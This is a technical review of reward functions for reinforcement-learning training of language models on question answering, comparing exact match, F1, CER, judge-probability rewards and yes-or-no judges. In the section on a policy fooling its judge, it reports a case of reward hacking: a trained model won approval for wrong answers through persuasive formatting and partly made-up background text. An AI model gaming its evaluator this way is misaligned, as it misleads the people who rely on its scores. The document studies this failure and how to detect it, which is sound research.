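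The CER scores, weighted by how often each answer occurs, average 0.35, which is also the exact-match rate. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two averages are always equal, so CER generalises exact match in the sense that it divides the same total reward differently among the answers. The equality limits padding and lists of guesses, since a policy that never wrote the reference in its exact form would have an average CER of 0. For the same reason, CER can reward a paraphrase only while the policy still sometimes writes the reference exactly.

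CER and exact match have equal averages but train different policies, because Xiao and colleagues treat each score as a fixed number during an update. The two would train the same policy if the algorithm accounted for how the scores change with the policy. In the example, "June 20, 1837" scores 0.25 above the average under CER, so training makes it more likely, while under exact match it scores 0.35 below the average and becomes less likely.

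CER still gives some credit to wrong answers. One training question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The reference answer, 14, scored 0.752, while 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. More likely, reasoning that ended in 13 could easily have ended in 14. The researchers trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's score with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a score of 0.313 still counted for less than a full score.

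Two models were trained on 50,000 university-level questions from subjects other than mathematics, and separately on 7,500 mathematics problems. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

| Training reward | 4B, general questions | 8B, general questions | 4B, mathematics | 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
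| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Handwritten rules, 0 or 1 | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Separate verifier model | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Average of CER and rules | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

CER beat exact match by 2.2 to 7.1 points. But the handwritten rules, which recognise equivalent answers but give no partial credit, did slightly better than CER after mathematics training and only 0.6 to 1.1 points worse after general training. As in R1-Searcher, most of the gain seems to come from accepting correct answers that exact match rejects.

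Averaging CER with the rules gave the best score in every column, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the paper reports one score per reward and model. The idea is plausible, because the rules reliably judge mathematical equivalence and CER covers answers that the rules can't compare. But none of the six tests required free-form prose answers, where CER should help most.

CER also takes longer to compute. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on general questions took 67.4 hours with CER and 45.2 with exact match. Using four pieces of reasoning per score instead of 16 cut the time to 55.6 hours and lowered the average score from 48.7 to 48.0. With only one, the probability of the answer cancels out of the formula, leaving just the probability of the reference. That version scored 46.4, about the same as exact match.

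### A judge's probability as the reward

A separate judge can also provide a graded score. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, show a judge the reference and the last line of the policy's response, and have it output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The binary reward is the verdict. The soft reward is

P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)),

where P(1) and P(0) are the judge's probabilities for the two outputs. If the judge gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the soft reward is 0.75.

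A reward of 0.75 expresses the judge's confidence that the whole answer is right, not the share of the answer that is right. Su and colleagues sample the binary verdict from the same probabilities, so an answer with a soft reward of 0.75 would get 1 about three times in four and 0 otherwise. The two rewards then have the same average, but the soft one is less noisy. Any advantage of the soft reward may come from this lower noise rather than from partial credit.

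They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on college exam questions with the answer options removed. The judge was either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or a 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy its verdicts. The REINFORCE++ row comes from the preprint (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also titled *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. The published paper leaves that row out and adds GRPO.

| Algorithm | Rule, 0 or 1 | 72B judge, binary | 72B judge, soft | 7B judge, binary | 7B judge, soft |
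|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

Soft scoring did better in all six published comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points, but did worse in both comparisons with REINFORCE++. On school mathematics, which only the preprint covers, soft and binary scores were always within 0.8 points of each other. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge was almost certain about those answers, in which case its probabilities would have been close to 0 or 1 anyway.

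The preprint also tests a graded reward based on word overlap, which always did worse than the binary rule, although a judge's graded score often helped in the same experiments. The reward is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. It ranks answers in the same order as F1 computed over sets of words, so it has the same fault, giving the wrong answer "20 June 1830" a higher score (0.50) than the correct sentence about Victoria (0.43). Models trained with it scored 3.6 to 9.7 points lower than those trained with the binary rule on the exam questions, and 10.3 to 15.5 points lower on mathematics. With REINFORCE, the trained model did worse on mathematics than the untrained one (41.7 against 43.4).

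The exact binary rule is unclear. The preprint describes it as checking whether the answer contains the reference, while the published paper describes it as an exact match on the final answer, yet both report the same scores. When training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% under the rule but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% under the trained judge. If the rule was containment, the drop may have come from the policy learning to pad its answers, as MaskSearch's did, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

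A judge's probabilities can also be less useful than its verdicts. With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the soft judge, accuracy fell from 15.0% before training to 10.9% after REINFORCE and 0.3% after RLOO. Su and colleagues explain that small models may give correct answers very low probabilities even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right. GRPO reached 27.1% with the same judge, perhaps because it rescales the scores within each group and so can use small differences between them.

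All these accuracy figures come from verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also supplied one of the rewards and was used to train the other judge. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's and with human judgements on 500 answers. But the evaluation favours policies trained to score well with that judge over those trained with the rule-based reward. The comparison between soft and binary scoring is fairer, because both used the same judges.

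A judge can instead rate how much of an answer is right. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) train a 9-billion-parameter search agent with a judge that scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, from incorrect to fully correct. They used a few fixed levels because they did not want to rely on the judge for finer distinctions. But their algorithm standardises rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does, so if all the other answers in a group score 0, an answer scoring 0.25 is reinforced as strongly as one scoring 1 would be. They do not report a version with a yes-or-no judge.

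### Yes-or-no judges

A yes-or-no judge can accept different wordings of a correct answer without giving partial credit to wrong or incomplete ones. If asked whether each answer means the same as "20 June 1837", a good judge would give 1 to "June 20, 1837" and to a full sentence stating that date, and 0 to "20 June 1830", to "1837" alone and to a list of three dates. The judge's instructions have to specify how to score borderline cases, such as a surname alone or an answer that names several candidates.

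Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a yes-or-no judge in a 7-billion-parameter search agent and kept everything else the same. Over three runs per reward, the agent trained with the judge did substantially better, though the paper shows this only as training curves. Together with a different algorithm and better training data, the judge raised the share of correct answers from 61.4% to 69.9%. Results elsewhere are mixed. A judge was the best of three rewards in MaskSearch, but exact match did better than a judge in LoongRL.

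The judge was a cheap model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and a stronger Gemini model scored the evaluation. The two models agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues read the other 28 and found the cheap model wrong on 15 and the stronger one on 13. An agent trained with an even cheaper judge from another company, GPT-5-Nano, did about equally well. Comparing a short answer with a reference therefore seems easy for current models. But agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how a judge will perform once a policy has trained against it for hundreds of steps.

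### A policy that learned to fool its judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a run in which a judge's verdicts became badly wrong. The run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o judged the answers using long instructions written for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. An answer judged correct received a reward of 1, and any other answer received 0.

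For about 400 steps, the policy stayed near its baseline. Over the next few hundred, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct rose from about 5% to about 95%, although the policy had never trained on SimpleQA. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95%. This was one of 16 runs across four models and four mixes of training rewards, and none of the others behaved this way.

The sudden jump made Jinyan Su suspicious. A simple program then checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words. On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% passed the check. Of the roughly 47 accepted responses, about 40 did not contain the reference answer. The untrained model's responses had passed the check slightly more often, at 8.0%. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the responses, and 16.0% passed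 the check.

The post doesn't explain why the judge accepted 31.3% in this test when the training curve had reached about 95%. The check is also crude, because it can reject a valid paraphrase. But for the untrained model, it missed only about one of the eight answers the judge accepted, so paraphrases are unlikely to account for 40.

The presentation had changed. The responses had become longer and more structured, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of supposed background, some of it made up. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. GPT-4o apparently graded responses more favorably when they were presented this way. Its mistakes were also consistent, so a majority vote would not have helped. When it judged the same responses five times, it gave 95% to 97% of them the same grade every time.

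An all-or-nothing reward does not protect against such a trick. An answer that fools the judge earns the full reward, and GRPO reinforces it strongly if the other answers in the group score 0.

To test whether formatting was the cause, Jinyan Su had GPT-4o add structure to the responses without changing their answers, and then judged them again. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. Two trained models that had not learned the trick gained 11 to 13 points. The exploiting policy's HotpotQA score fell by 4 points, which fits the idea that its formatting already suited the judge, but the 10-point rise in its SimpleQA score does not fit this explanation.

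The test also assumes that GPT-4o did not change the answers themselves. A stronger model asked to tidy up a wrong answer may correct it, and the post reports no check for this. The gains for the ordinary models were mostly larger when GPT-5 did the rewriting, which could be due to better formatting or to more corrections. Running the reference check on the rewritten responses would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

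Jinyan Su then switched to a simpler judge, with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. The problem has not come back in many later runs. This is encouraging, but 15 of the 16 runs with the old judge avoided the problem too. Showing the judge only a short final answer instead of the whole response should also help, because it leaves the policy less room for persuasive formatting. The reference check takes almost no compute and can run throughout training. If the share of answers the judge accepts rises while the share containing the reference stays flat, someone should read the answers.

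### Longer answers that are just as correct

A gap between a judge and a string metric can also mean that the string metric is wrong. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) used a small decision model of the same name as the only reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO. The decision model assigns a probability to each of several listed options. It passes its input through the same layers up to eight times, and its probabilities can be read after any pass, or loop. More loops generally make it more accurate.

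The policy answered 2WikiMultiHopQA questions from five supplied paragraphs. It wrote eight answers to each question, and SanSi received the distinct ones as options. Each answer's reward was the probability that SanSi gave it. The reward never used the reference answers. Gan and colleagues trained three policies with each version of the reward and tested them on 3,000 questions. A much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the test answers with the references. The table gives percentages, except for length.

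| Reward | Judged correct | Exact match | Contains the reference | F1 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 39.5 | 2.6 |
| SanSi after 1 loop | 37.5 | 9.6 | 38.5 | 29.1 | 5.5 |
| SanSi after 2 loops | 46.0 | 19.6 | 45.0 | 39.5 | 4.3 |
| SanSi after 4 loops | 51.1 | 29.4 | 49.7 | 45.8 | 3.9 |
| SanSi after 8 loops | 52.1 | 32.2 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 3.6 |

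With the one-loop reward, the share of answers judged correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%, while exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%. The policy had learned to write answers twice as long. With the eight-loop reward, the share judged correct rose by 15.1 points, but exact match showed no improvement.

The extra words were mostly harmless, as in the answer "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". After training with the eight-loop reward, 17.5% of answers contained the reference along with other words, and the grader accepted 95.6% of these. Under every reward, at most 0.7% of answers listed several candidates, so the policies did not hedge as MaskSearch's did.

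The reward did little to keep answers short, because the program merged similar answers before calling SanSi. It treated two answers as one option if their F1 with each other was at least 0.8. A two-word name and the same name with one extra word have an F1 of exactly 0.8, so they earned the same reward.

The grader's verdicts are more trustworthy here than GPT-4o's were in the HotpotQA run, because no policy trained on them. Gan and colleagues also tested the grader, which accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a reference exactly and rejected all 499 that they had paired with the wrong question. When they reworded its instructions, it gave 97.4% of 500 answers the same label as before.

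Exact match therefore measures both whether an answer is right and whether it has the same form as the reference. Comparing policies by exact match favours one trained on it, because that policy learns both, while a policy trained on another reward may learn only to be right. F1 has a weaker version of the same bias, since it fell by 10.4 points under the one-loop reward.

This affects how to read the earlier comparisons. In the 0.8-billion-parameter experiment, the F1-trained agents scored higher on exact match than the agents trained on it, and their lead in correct answers may have been larger still. In Search-R1++, plain F1 training scored lower than exact-match training, but it also produced slightly longer answers, so some of its deficit may reflect how the answers were worded rather than whether they were correct.

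Containment stayed within 2.5 points of the grader in every row of the SanSi table and took almost no compute. It agreed this closely because these policies seldom listed guesses. For a policy that does list them, containment would be the most misleading string metric, so it is safest to use it alongside exact match, answer length and an independent judge's verdict on a sample of answers.
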